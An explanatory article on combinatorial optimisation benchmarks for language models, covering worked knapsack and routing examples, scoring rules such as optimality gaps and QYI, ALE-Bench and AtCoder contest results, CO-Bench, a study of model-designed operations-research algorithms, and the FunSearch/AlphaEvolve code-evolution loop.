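# Combinatorial reasoning benchmarks as measures of AI progress in optimisation and algorithm design

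## What the benchmarks ask and how they score an answer

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best of a finite but usually enormous number of options, such as the shortest round trip through a list of cities or the cheapest roster for an airline's crews. It belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and allocation. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, write the general problem as minimising an objective function $f(x)$ over whole-number values of $x$ that satisfy a list of constraints.

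A combinatorial benchmark is a fixed collection of combinatorial problems together with a scorer, a program that checks each submitted answer and gives it a number. Researchers use these benchmarks to test large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They interpret the scores as signs of how far AI can help with industrial planning, scientific computing and the discovery of new algorithms. Whether the scores support that interpretation depends largely on which problems a benchmark includes and how it scores the answers.

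### A knapsack with three items

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the bag has a limited capacity. The task is to choose the items with the greatest total value that fit. Take a capacity of 10 and three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |

A problem with its numbers filled in, like this one, is called an instance. An answer that satisfies every constraint is a feasible solution. Choosing A and B is infeasible because together they weigh 11.

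The best choice is B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 48. A simple rule is to take the item with the best value per unit of weight, then the next best that still fits, and so on. This rule picks A, which leaves 4 units of room, too little for B or C, so the bag ends up worth 30. The rule is a heuristic, a method that looks for a good answer quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Its optimality gap here, the shortfall from the optimum as a percentage of the optimum, is (48 − 30) / 48, or 37.5%.

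Three items have only eight subsets, so anyone can find the 48 by listing them all. Each additional item doubles the number of subsets. Sixty items have 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need more than 36 years. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more items in the same time.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

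The word "all" matters. Many knapsacks are easy. A method called dynamic programming goes through the items one at a time and records the best value $V(i, w)$ that the first $i$ items can give at each capacity $w$. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$, and fits, then

$$V(i, w) = \max\{\,V(i-1, w),\; V(i-1, w - w_i) + v_i\,\}.$$

The two terms are the best value without the item and the best value with it. Sixty items and a capacity of 1,000 need a table of about 60,000 entries, which a laptop fills almost at once. The table becomes too large only when the weights have many digits. So a reader can infer little from the label "NP-hard" about whether a benchmark's instances are difficult.

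An exact solver is a program that can prove an answer optimal if it has enough time. It splits a problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the best answer. In the small knapsack, if A goes in, nothing else fits and the value is 30. If A stays out, B and C both fit and the value is 48. These are the only two cases, so 48 is the optimum. Some of the benchmarks described below use Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, for comparison.

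Solvers also compute bounds, which are limits on how good any answer can be. If items could be cut, A plus four-fifths of B would fill the bag and be worth 49.2, so no packing of whole items can be worth more. A solver with the packing worth 48 and a bound of 49.2 has found the best answer but has not yet proved it. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives the example of a run that has already found the optimum while the reported gap between its answer and the bound is still 40%, and that spends all its remaining time lowering the bound.

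### Five kinds of task

In the simplest task, the model reads a description of the knapsack and writes the answer directly, as "B and C". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, NLCO, in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*. It presents 43 types of problem as everyday scenarios and allows neither code nor outside solvers. To make this workable, they had to shrink the problems, for example by sampling 20 points from a network of 200. A good score is evidence that a model can satisfy many constraints at once in its written reasoning. It is weak evidence about industrial use, because nobody would schedule airline crews this way. A model that scores badly might still be able to write an excellent scheduling program.

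Other tests require a formulation, which translates a problem described in words into variables, constraints and an objective. For the knapsack, each item gets a variable that is 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out, and the formulation is to maximise $30x_A + 24x_B + 24x_C$ subject to $6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C \le 10$. A solver then finds the solution. In NL4Opt, an early competition of this type, entrants first identified the objective, constraints and variables in a text and then assembled the mathematical model. Success shows careful reading and a grasp of modelling, but not an ability to search, because the solver does the searching. Xiu and colleagues also stress that the quality of a formulation greatly affects how efficiently it can be solved, which marking it simply right or wrong doesn't capture.

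When the task is to write a heuristic, the model produces a program and the scorer runs it on instances withheld during development. *HeuriGym* (2025) is a typical example. Its nine problems include airline crew pairing and protein sequence design. The model receives a problem description and the bare outline of a function, with no hint about which algorithm to use. It revises its program over several rounds, using results from about five small demonstration instances, and the final program is scored on a separate set of instances at least ten times as large. Of the five tasks, this one is closest to an algorithm designer's daily work. But the score alone cannot distinguish a new idea from a well-tuned textbook method, or a good designer from a mediocre one with many attempts.

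A model may instead have to speed up an existing program. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which repackages many benchmarks to run on common infrastructure, covers two benchmarks of this kind. AlgoTune has 154 tasks from fields such as signal processing, cryptography and graph algorithms, and GSO has 102 tasks drawn from Python code repositories. The score depends only on running time, provided the program's output stays correct. This tests a useful engineering skill, but a large speed-up may come from a compiled language or a well-tuned library, without any change to the underlying algorithm.

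The most ambitious task is to find an algorithm or a bound that nobody knew, so there is no answer key. The standard early example is FunSearch, a system that has a language model propose changes to programs and then builds on the programs that score best. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) credits it with heuristics that beat human-designed ones on bin packing and on the cap set problem, a question in pure mathematics about large sets of points with no three in a line. A checked discovery is hard to explain as recall of a published answer. But a list of discoveries doesn't give a success rate unless the researchers also publish the attempts that found nothing.

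### Scoring rules

The same answer can look respectable or poor, depending on the rule. Here is the packing worth 30 from the small knapsack:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | weight 6, limit 10 | yes |
| Optimal | 30 against 48 | no |
| Gap, divided by the optimum | (48 − 30) / 48 | 37.5% |
| Gap, divided by the value found | (48 − 30) / 30 | 60% |
| Ratio to the best known answer | 30 / 48 | 0.625 |

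Feasibility comes first, because a schedule that assigns one pilot to two planes at once is useless, however little it costs. The usual measure is the share of instances that get a feasible answer. Sun and colleagues also report a stricter measure, under which a system fails a whole problem if it breaks a constraint or times out on any instance. By that measure, even their conventional solvers passed only 61.1% of problems, and the best AI system passed 55.5%.

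For feasible answers the common measure is the gap,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|f - f^*|}{|f^*|},$$

where $f$ is the value of the submitted answer and $f^*$ is the optimum or some stated reference. Exact solvers report a slightly different quantity, the distance between the best answer found and the current bound, and they disagree about what to divide it by. Gurobi divides by the value found. According to a reply in a thread on its support forum, *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values and positive best bound values*, the solver BARON divides by the bound, GAMS by the larger of the two numbers and SCIP by the smaller. With the bound down at 48, BARON and GAMS would put the packing worth 30 at 37.5% and the other two at 60%.

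Ratios avoid some of this. The main score in CO-Bench is

$$s = \frac{\min\{|f|, |f^*|\}}{\max\{|f|, |f^*|\}},$$

with 0 for an infeasible answer or a crash. The formula works for costs and for values alike, but it has an odd side effect: an answer that beats the best known one also scores below 1. *HeuriGym* instead divides the expert's cost by the program's cost and caps the result at 1, so that beating the expert counts the same as matching the expert. The average of these capped ratios over the feasible answers is the quality, the share of instances with a feasible answer is the yield, and the headline score is their harmonic mean:

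$$\text{QYI} = \frac{2 \times \text{quality} \times \text{yield}}{\text{quality} + \text{yield}}.$$

A program that gives feasible answers to half the instances, each at 0.9 of the expert's standard, has a QYI (quality-yield index) of 0.64. If the failures count as zeros in a plain average, as in CO-Bench, the same program scores 0.45. Both scores are correct, but comparing them directly is misleading. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (October 2026) still uses the index, scoring its programs by quality, yield and QYI on held-out instances.

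*ConstraintBench* (2026), which tests direct answers from six models on 200 tasks, shows most clearly how much the scoring rule can matter. Feasible answers averaged between 89% and 96% of the optimum, but no model gave an answer that was both feasible and optimal on more than 30.5% of the tasks. On facility location, the problem of deciding where to put warehouses or similar sites, 85.0% of answers were feasible and none was optimal, with a median gap of 9.41%. Such feasible answers could be good enough for a firm that needs a decent plan quickly, but they score zero if only optimal answers pass.

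Speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. AlgoTune combines the speed-ups $S_1, \dots, S_n$ on its tasks by the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{n}{1/S_1 + \dots + 1/S_n},$$

which stops one spectacular result from carrying the rest. Speed-ups of 1 and 9 have an ordinary average of 5 and a harmonic mean of 1.8. Timing is also noisy. When the makers of *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* ran GSO's own reference solutions through its test, 13 of the 102 failed, because they did not come out faster than the original code consistently enough. The AlgoTune set-up deals with noise by timing each program ten times on each of 100 instances.

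The last common scoring rule ranks a program against human contestants. In *ALE-Bench*, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) take problems from past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, find where a program's total score would have placed it among the original contestants, and convert that rank into a performance figure that usually lies between 0 and 3,500. They advise averaging these figures instead of using AtCoder's own rating, which one exceptional result can inflate. OpenAI's o3 model, writing its programs without long refinement, was below the human average on average performance (1,044 against 1,260) but above it on rating (1,456 against 1,414).

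### Reference, time limit and instance size

When a benchmark scores answers against a reference, the difficulty of scoring well depends on how good the reference is. On the 36 problems in CO-Bench, programs written by language models beat the conventional solvers on 25 and the best known answers on 3. The conventional solvers were strong products, but Sun and colleagues had spent only about 30 minutes per problem choosing and tuning them, whereas the best known answers had accumulated over decades of research. On the large industrial problems in *FrontierOR* (2026), the top model's success rate falls from 0.39 to 0.22 when specialised algorithms from the research literature replace Gurobi as the standard. For 52.3% of that benchmark's large instances, the reference is the best answer Gurobi found without proving it optimal, so a better answer may exist.

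Time limits also bias the comparison. CO-Bench allows ten seconds on one processor per instance, a limit chosen to put exact solutions out of reach for most instances. This favours quick heuristics, whereas a ten-hour limit would favour exact solvers. Which limit is fair depends on how long the user can wait, which is less when redirecting delivery vans than when deciding where to build a depot.

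Comparisons of running time can also mislead when only one method proves its answer optimal. Suppose that a solver finds the best packing in one second and needs an hour to prove that it is optimal, while a heuristic finds the same packing in two seconds and stops. The heuristic is recorded as 1,800 times faster, although it took longer to find the packing and offers no proof.

Benchmarks also differ in the size of their instances. In Sun and colleagues' comparison table, the largest test instance has 3 variables in NL4Opt, 24 in NPHardEval (an earlier test of direct answers) and 11,000 in CO-Bench. On tiny instances, a model can score well by luck. The small knapsack has five feasible packings, so a random feasible guess is optimal one time in five. Jiang and colleagues ran every problem at three sizes, and scores fell steadily as size increased. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached the optimum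 on 80.1% of small instances, 54.9% of medium ones and 36.3% of large ones, and even the large ones were small enough to reason through in text. The share of its answers that were feasible fell much less, from 95.3% on small instances to 79.7% on large ones. An overall average for such a model mostly reflects how many instances of each size the test contains.

### The older solver libraries

Much of this material is older than language models. Early papers on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, printed the distances between the cities. According to the University of Waterloo's *TSP Test Data*, this became impractical as the instances grew, and in 1990 Gerhard Reinelt gathered the examples into one library, TSPLIB. It holds more than 100 instances, ranging from 14 cities to 85,900. Reinelt (1991) says the aim was to provide a broad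 set of test problems from various sources, with known lower and upper bounds for each. The library's page, Heidelberg University's *TSPLIB*, also provides optimal solutions and has listed no plans for new instances since 2013.

OR-Library, which J. E. Beasley maintains, covers a much wider range of problems and supplies most of CO-Bench, but its answers are less complete. For the assortment problem, which concerns cutting rectangular pieces from stock sheets, it provides 12 instances, points to heuristic values in a 1985 paper and lists the optimal values as unknown.

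MIPLIB, which dates from 1992, collects mixed-integer programs. These are problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, as in the knapsack formulation above. *MIPLIB 2017*, by Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, kept 1,065 instances from more than 5,000 candidates and selected 240 of them for comparing solvers. With hardware held fixed, the leading commercial solvers became roughly three times as fast on the previous edition's benchmark instances between 2011 and the end of 2018, a gain of about 16% a year from better algorithms.

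All three libraries exist to compare solvers or algorithms on the same problems. MIPLIB's makers warn against using average speed on their set to choose a solver for a particular job, and each of the eight solvers they tried was the fastest on at least one instance. Published answers did little harm in these comparisons because conventional solvers, unlike language models, do not learn from web pages. The libraries' designers had no reason to plan for language models.

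### Four views of the scores

Some researchers take high scores as evidence that language models have become skilled at designing algorithms. Others attribute the scores mainly to how much search a system does and how the test is set up. Another objection is that the tests leave out the hard part of real problems, so even a legitimate high score is weak evidence of usefulness in industry. Some would rather judge progress by new algorithms and proofs than by benchmark scores.

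## The view that scores show skill at designing algorithms

Researchers who take high scores as evidence of design skill base their argument on the nature of the tasks. Hard routing and scheduling problems have no known optimum, so a model cannot score well by reciting memorised answers. Its program has to find good answers to new instances. Scoring is also done by a program, so a lenient judge cannot raise the result. Imajuku and colleagues, who built ALE-Bench from problems of this kind, point out that scores can keep rising after AI systems have overtaken the best human experts. Live contests provide the most persuasive evidence, because people and AI systems see a new problem at the same time and have the same number of hours to work on it.

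### How ALE-Bench works

ALE-Bench is short for ALgorithm Engineering Benchmark. Three of its six creators work at AtCoder and three at Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company. They took 40 problems from past AtCoder Heuristic Contests, a series that began in 2021 and typically draws about 1,000 people per contest. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two. Contestants submit a program, which usually has between 2 and 10 seconds to run on each instance of the problem.

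ALE-Bench reproduces a contest as a timed session. The AI system reads the problem statement, writes a program and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of AtCoder's judging environment with one processor and 2 GiB of memory. For each of 50 public instances, the sandbox returns the score, the running time and any error messages. The system also receives the instance generator, as human contestants do, so it can create new instances, and it can view a picture of what its program did. It can revise and retest the program as often as time allows. It then makes a single submission, which is scored privately on the instances that decided the original contest.

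The private score then becomes a performance figure, based on the rank it would have earned in the original contest. AtCoder calculates these figures with a method similar to the Elo system used in chess. Its top colour band, red, starts at 2,800.

The rules put every submitted program under the same limits but don't limit the computing power a system may use while it develops the program. They forbid human help once the session has started and bar the system from web pages that mention AtCoder or the name of the problem.

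### A delivery problem

In AHC006, the sixth contest in the series, contestants wrote a program to plan a courier's route. The map is a square 800 units wide with the office in the middle. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a customer. The program must choose exactly 50 orders and plan a route that starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier moves only horizontally and vertically and can carry any number of meals.

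An example with two orders shows where the savings come from. Suppose the first order goes from a restaurant at (500, 400) to a customer at (700, 400), and the second from (600, 400) to (700, 500). A courier who completes the first order before starting the second travels 100 + 200 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 1,000 units, including the trip back. A courier who picks up both meals on the way out travels 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 400 = 800 units.

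For a route of length $T$, the contest awards

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\left(\frac{10^8}{1000 + T}\right),$$

so the first route would earn 50,000 points and the second 55,556. The scorer adds up the points over 100 instances, and a submission that fails on even one of them gets zero.

With 50 orders, there are too many routes for anyone to compare them all, and the program has two seconds. There are about $9 \times 10^{84}$ ways to choose the orders. Each choice gives 100 stops, and since the courier must visit each restaurant before its customer, there are $100!/2^{50}$, or about $8 \times 10^{142}$, possible sequences.

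A common approach to such problems is simulated annealing. The program starts from any valid route and tries small changes, such as moving one stop or swapping one order for another. It keeps every change that shortens the route, and it keeps a change that lengthens the route by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/\theta}$, where the "temperature" $\theta$ falls towards zero during the run. At a temperature of 100, the program has a 61% chance of keeping a change that adds 50 units. At a temperature of 10, the chance is less than 1%. Accepting longer routes early in the run lets the program escape from a poor arrangement that no single small change would improve.

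Simulated annealing is a standard textbook method, so scores depend on the details: which changes to try, how to calculate their effects quickly enough to try a great many in two seconds, and how fast to lower the temperature. People who hold the skill view count working out these details as real design work, and it is much of what contestants who work in industrial optimisation are good at.

### Results on ALE-Bench

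In the first results, from 2025, none of the 22 models, including o3, reached a performance of 2,000 on any problem without long refinement. Four hours of feedback helped a great deal, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini reached an average performance of 1,520, which would put it in the top 22.3% of human contestants. Its rating of 2,104 would put it in the top 11.8%, but a few exceptional results inflated that figure. Its performance was much less consistent than the rating implied. Humans with similar ratings reach 1,600 on 56.2% of problems, while o4-mini did so on 32.5%, although it reached 2,400 or more as often as they do.

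Sakana AI also built its own system, ALE-Agent, around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like FunSearch, it uses code evolution, in which a language model proposes programs and the system scores them and builds on selected ones. ALE-Agent keeps a tree of programs and picks the most promising one based on its score on 50 local instances and the share it handles correctly. It then prompts Gemini for 30 different successors at once, including expert hints on topics such as better moves for simulated annealing.

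On a ten-problem version of the benchmark, the basic agent averaged 1,167. The expert hints and extra rounds of revision raised that to 1,264. Adding the wide search raised it to 1,879, in the top 6.8%, and cost about $100 per problem. The underlying model was the same throughout, so most of the improvement came from trying more programs, which weakens the claim that the score measures the model's skill. The gain was also uneven. With the wide search, the agent averaged 2,285 on short contests and 1,474 on long ones.

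Later systems have scored slightly higher. In January 2026 *KAPSO* (2026) reported an average of 1,909 for an agent called Leeroo, 30 points above ALE-Agent, though on so few problems the difference could easily be noise. Systems have made more progress on one problem, AHC039, which asks for a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that meets certain constraints. ALE-Agent's best program for it in 2025 would have come fifth in the original contest. By November 2026, an agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) had written a program that outscored the human winner's on the 150 official private instances. Beating the human winner on AHC039 is weaker evidence of skill than a high average would be, because the problem is a popular test for such systems and *KAPSO* notes that ALE-Agent did not repeat its very high score on similar short contests.

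A Stanford compilation of results on the benchmark of Imajuku and colleagues covers 102 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it records only whether the judge accepted each program. The judge accepts any program that runs within the limits and produces a valid answer, however poor. The acceptance rate is 100% for GPT-5.1, 96% for Claude Fable 5 and 98% for the 2025 model o4-mini. Models now produce valid programs routinely, so the acceptance rate no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), in its version of 21 March 2026, measures quality. In its basic setting, it samples 15 programs from each model and enters the one with the median score, so that one lucky program does not decide the model's place.

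### The contest record

ALE-Agent entered its first live contests in the spring of 2025, with AtCoder's permission and under the same rules as the human contestants. It came 154th in AHC046, in the top 16%. In AHC047, a four-hour contest on 18 May, it came 21st out of more than 1,000. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, the agent climbed from 82nd place to 21st during its run by giving simulated annealing a wider range of moves. The company also reported that the agent sometimes could not fix its own bugs, misjudged how long its code would take to run, and kept polishing parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

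That summer OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for leading competitive programmers. The model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same conditions as the finalists. It led early, lost the lead midway and finished second to the programmer known as Psyho.

The first outright win came on 14 December 2025, when ALE-Agent beat 804 human contestants in AHC058. Programs had to plan 500 steps of investment in a hierarchy of machines, where the lowest level makes apples and each higher level makes the machines below it. Each purchase brings returns only later, as with compound interest, and an early commitment to the wrong type of machine is hard to reverse with small changes. ALE-Agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with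 the contestant yosupo and moved ahead for good after about two and a half hours.

The winning program is the best single piece of evidence for the skill view. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected contestants to find a broad plan and then refine it by simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also built a plan and refined it, but during the refinement it could discard and rebuild a large part of the plan, which let it switch strategy late. It also assigned a notional value, which Sakana AI calls "virtual power", to machines that were not yet running. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models and was "stunned" by the result. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, said that earlier ALE-Agent programs had stayed within what the problem authors expected and that this one went beyond it.

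Both comments appear on the winner's own website, and Iwata is one of ALE-Bench's makers, but both experts included some criticism. Nochide thought humans had still done better at building the initial plan, which required insight from experiment. Iwata noted that yosupo's program also used large rebuilding moves, so the AI's general idea was not unique, though it matched that of a very strong human contestant working within the same four hours. Despite this win, ALE-Agent was not the best contestant overall. Its results to that point gave it a virtual rating of 2,592, or 66th among active contestants.

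In July 2026 OpenAI's systems came first in both the heuristic and the algorithm divisions of the World Tour Finals. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers, so a program is either right or wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the match in that division, an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored. The AI system had no internet access. It solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. Two hours in, it had still not solved two of the problems after several attempts, and it solved the first of them about three hours in. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

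The following month, a system achieved a similar result outside AtCoder, at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, under the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The top human scored 498.27. Three organisations have now won on new problems, so the record is hard to attribute to one company's favourable set-up or to answers already in the training data.

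The AI entrants arguably had far more resources than the human contestants. In AHC058, ALE-Agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times. This amounted to a call every three seconds for four hours and cost about $1,300 in total. Sakana AI estimates that a person might revise a program a dozen times at most in such a contest. Minaiev described OpenAI's winning entry in the algorithm division as a model with a small amount of surrounding software to expand its computing during the contest, but The Decoder gives no figure for how much it used. Ginsburg provides a rough idea of how much such methods add. On the 2025 olympiad problems, a smaller model scored 291 after special training, and 468 when it could also generate, test and refine many solutions.

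A company that wants a good scheduling program has no reason to care whether it took twelve drafts or a thousand, and $1,300 is little to pay for one that beats 804 contestants. The submitted programs also ran under identical limits, so the AI's was the better program. But a contest result cannot show that the AI has better judgement per attempt than a human expert, and Nochide's reading of the logs suggests that in December 2025 it did not. In contests that last a week or two, people have time for many more drafts, and ALE-Agent's advantage in those contests in 2025 was correspondingly smaller.

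### Comparisons with solvers and published methods

CO-Bench also provides evidence from outside contests. AI programs beat conventional solvers on 25 of its 36 problems, and all of these wins came from greedy refinement, a simple procedure that prompts OpenAI's o3-mini 64 times to improve its best program so far. FunSearch, running on the same model, had the highest average score, 0.842, compared with 0.797 for the conventional solvers. Without refinement, the best model averaged only 0.65.

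The baseline that the AI programs beat is less clear than the headline result makes it seem. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues called it "Human Expert" and explained that they had worked on the problems themselves, with search engines and AI tools allowed. The published version describes it as tuned conventional solvers. Either way, it represents an informed person's half-hour attempt. That was still a much stronger baseline than a general solver used without that effort, since Gurobi alone averaged about 0.32 in the first version.

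CO-Bench also shows in unusual detail how the programs improve. On the travelling salesman problem, greedy refinement first made the code faster, then added random disturbances to escape from poor tours, then simulated annealing, and finally different settings for problems of different sizes. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models excel at applying established techniques but fail at novelty. The final programs for 9 of the 36 problems relied on existing solvers, using general-purpose packages rather than the best specialist ones. These findings are compatible with the skill view, since most human engineers also work by combining known techniques, but they rule out counting the 25 wins as 25 new algorithms.

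The most careful evidence for the view comes from *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) by Baek, an operations researcher at New York University. Baek gives the model one plain prompt with no hints about methods and lets it run Python for up to an hour of computing time, without Gurobi or any similar solver. The study leaves out most of the added steps that complicate other results, such as code evolution and choosing the best of many runs.

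Baek tests the models at two levels. At level 1, the model receives one instance with all its numbers and returns a solution to it. At level 2, it receives only a description of the type of problem and the rough range of the numbers, and must return an algorithm that can solve any instance of that type within 30 seconds. Level 2 is the stricter test of design because the algorithm is fixed before the evaluation begins, so the model cannot tailor it to a particular case.

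The problems come from three areas. Inventory problems involve deciding how much stock to order when deliveries take time and demand is uncertain. Queueing problems involve deciding which waiting job each server should handle next. Assortment problems involve choosing which products to offer when customers who cannot find one item may switch to another or leave. For each instance, Baek compared the model with the best method that earlier papers had reported on it, including exact optima where these were available. The table shows the average reduction in cost or increase in revenue achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of four models.

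| Type of problem | Instances | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, unmet demand lost, fixed delivery time | 19 | +1.32% | +1.27% |
| Inventory, unmet demand lost, random delivery time | 7 | +1.55% | +0.60% |
| Inventory, two suppliers | 6 | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| Inventory, warehouse supplying ten stores | 2 | +22.78% | +11.21% |
| Queueing, small networks | 7 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Queueing, larger networks | 6 | +5.50% | +5.00% |
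| Assortment, three types | 3,393 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

(For assortment, level 1 covers a sample of 156 instances.) Many of the zeros are good results, because the comparison was with an optimal or nearly optimal solution. The large gain for the warehouse problem was measured on two instances, against a simple rule. On five of the six larger queueing networks, a single level 2 algorithm beat a neural network that earlier researchers had trained separately for each instance.

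In one of Baek's checks, the model could not run any code while designing its algorithm. Its level 2 algorithm for the fixed-delivery inventory problem still beat the best tuned rival at all six delivery times tested, by margins within 0.4 percentage points of the original's. Trial and error during the design cannot explain that result, although the finished algorithm does tune its own settings when it receives an instance. On the larger queueing networks, however, removing testing turned an average gain of 5.0% into a loss of 2.4%. In another check, repeating each level 2 request ten times mostly gave similar results, so the published figures were not due to luck, although three of the 100 algorithms were unusable.

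The four models also differ sharply, though they were all released within eight months. On six small inventory instances with known optima, the level 2 algorithm from GPT-5.1 (November 2025) found solutions that cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum. Solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm (July 2026) cost at most 0.14% more. The prompts and computing limits were the same, so the difference comes from the models.

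Baek then looked inside the algorithms. For the fixed-delivery inventory problem, GPT-5.6 Sol's rule estimates how much stock will remain just before the new order arrives, with mean $\hat{m}$ and variance $\hat{v}$, and orders

$$q = \min\{\bar{q},\ (T - \hat{m} - \gamma\sqrt{\hat{v}})^+\},$$

where $T$ is a target level, $\bar{q}$ is the largest order allowed, $\gamma$ is a tuned number and the superscript plus turns negative amounts into zero. In every case Baek tested, the best $\gamma$ was negative, which adds a safety margin when the future is uncertain. With a target of 20, an expected remainder of 12, a standard deviation of 4 and $\gamma = -0.5$, the rule orders 10 units. Without the last term it would order 8.

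That shorter rule is already in the research literature as projected inventory-level control, but the paper that supplied the instances did not include it among the rivals. When Baek tuned both versions, the extra term lowered costs by 0.447% on average, so most of the model's advantage over the rivals seems to come from a known idea that they lacked. Similarly, in queueing, the model's rule is a small variant of a family published in 2005, and the older rules perform practically as well once tuned. Baek finds no major new algorithmic principle in either case. Choosing the right idea from a large literature and making it work is still a skill that firms pay for.

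The assortment results need more caution. In one of the three types, all 628 published instances have a hidden regularity that makes them easy to solve exactly, because each product has only two possible patterns of appeal to customers. Baek therefore generated new instances without this regularity. The algorithms did well on those too, but so did a simple method that adds and swaps products one at a time. The evidence from new inventory instances is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's fixed algorithms beat the tuned rivals on every one, while Claude Fable 5's beat them on 13 of 30 with fixed delivery times.

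### Problems that come fully specified

In all these tests, someone has already turned a practical difficulty into a precise problem. The courier in AHC006 knows every order in advance, never meets traffic and can carry any number of meals. Contestants also receive the program that generates the instances, so they can practise on unlimited instances from the distribution used for scoring. A delivery firm has no such generator, and its staff may disagree about whether a late meal is worse than a long route. Baek deliberately left out these stages to isolate algorithm design, and lists formulation, measurement, validation and deployment as remaining work. When models receive the large industrial problems in *FrontierOR* as prose, their success rates are much lower.

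The tests also tend to have AI systems write programs from scratch. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) observes that CO-Bench does not directly test whether an AI system can understand a mature solver, find the parts worth changing and coordinate changes across them. In fields with a long research history, such as the travelling salesman problem, further progress often has to come from improving existing solvers, because a new program would first have to match decades of refinement.

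The scores do measure design skill, but that skill depends on how narrowly someone has defined the problem, as Baek's queueing experiment shows. When asked for a separate algorithm for each type of network, GPT-5.6 Sol was essentially optimal on the seven small networks. When asked for one algorithm for all networks of up to 7 servers and 21 queues, it returned a reasonable-looking general rule that was 2.8% to 98.2% worse than optimal on those same seven. The mathematics was fully specified both times, but in the successful runs the researcher had also divided the networks into types.

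## The view that scores show search effort and test set-up

Baek's queueing algorithm was nearly perfect or badly wrong depending on how the researcher had divided up the problem. Some researchers think this kind of dependence is typical. In their view, a score reflects the whole set-up: the language model, the number of attempts it gets, the hints in its prompt, the program it starts from and the scorer that people designed. Published results usually differ in several of these at once, so a high score shows that the set-up works, but not how much the model contributed or whether an elaborate search method was worth using.

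The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. Suppose one in every thousand programs a model writes would beat the best known answer. A single attempt almost always fails, but the best of 2,000 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. Automatic scoring makes this many attempts practical because it identifies a successful program without human effort. The wide search that raised ALE-Agent's scores on ALE-Bench also relied on automatic scoring.

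### The code evolution loop

Code evolution organises its attempts more. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, set the pattern by showing a language model a few earlier programs and asking for a better version of one function. It also split the stored programs into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success could not crowd out the rest. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can rewrite whole codebases, using a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to make fewer, better suggestions. Open systems with the same basic design soon followed, including OpenEvolve, a free reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, which aims for good results with fewer attempts.

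The usual demonstration is a packing problem. The task is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Circle $i$ has centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, and the program must maximise $\sum r_i$ subject to

$$r_i \le \min\{x_i,\; 1 - x_i,\; y_i,\; 1 - y_i\}, \qquad r_i + r_j \le \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}.$$

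The first condition keeps each circle inside the square, and the second stops circles $i$ and $j$ from overlapping. The loop runs as follows.

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scorer.
2. The system picks a stored program as the parent, usually one with a good score, and puts it into a prompt, often with a few other programs for inspiration.
3. The model proposes changes to the parent. In the version that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, it writes out passages of code to find and the passages that should replace them.
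4. The scorer runs the new program, checks the packing for overlaps and adds up the radii.
5. The system stores the new program with its score, drops weaker ones when the store is full, and goes back to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's program store also favours variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances a program's score against traits such as length and complexity, so an unusual but promising program can stay in the store for a while alongside higher-scoring ones.

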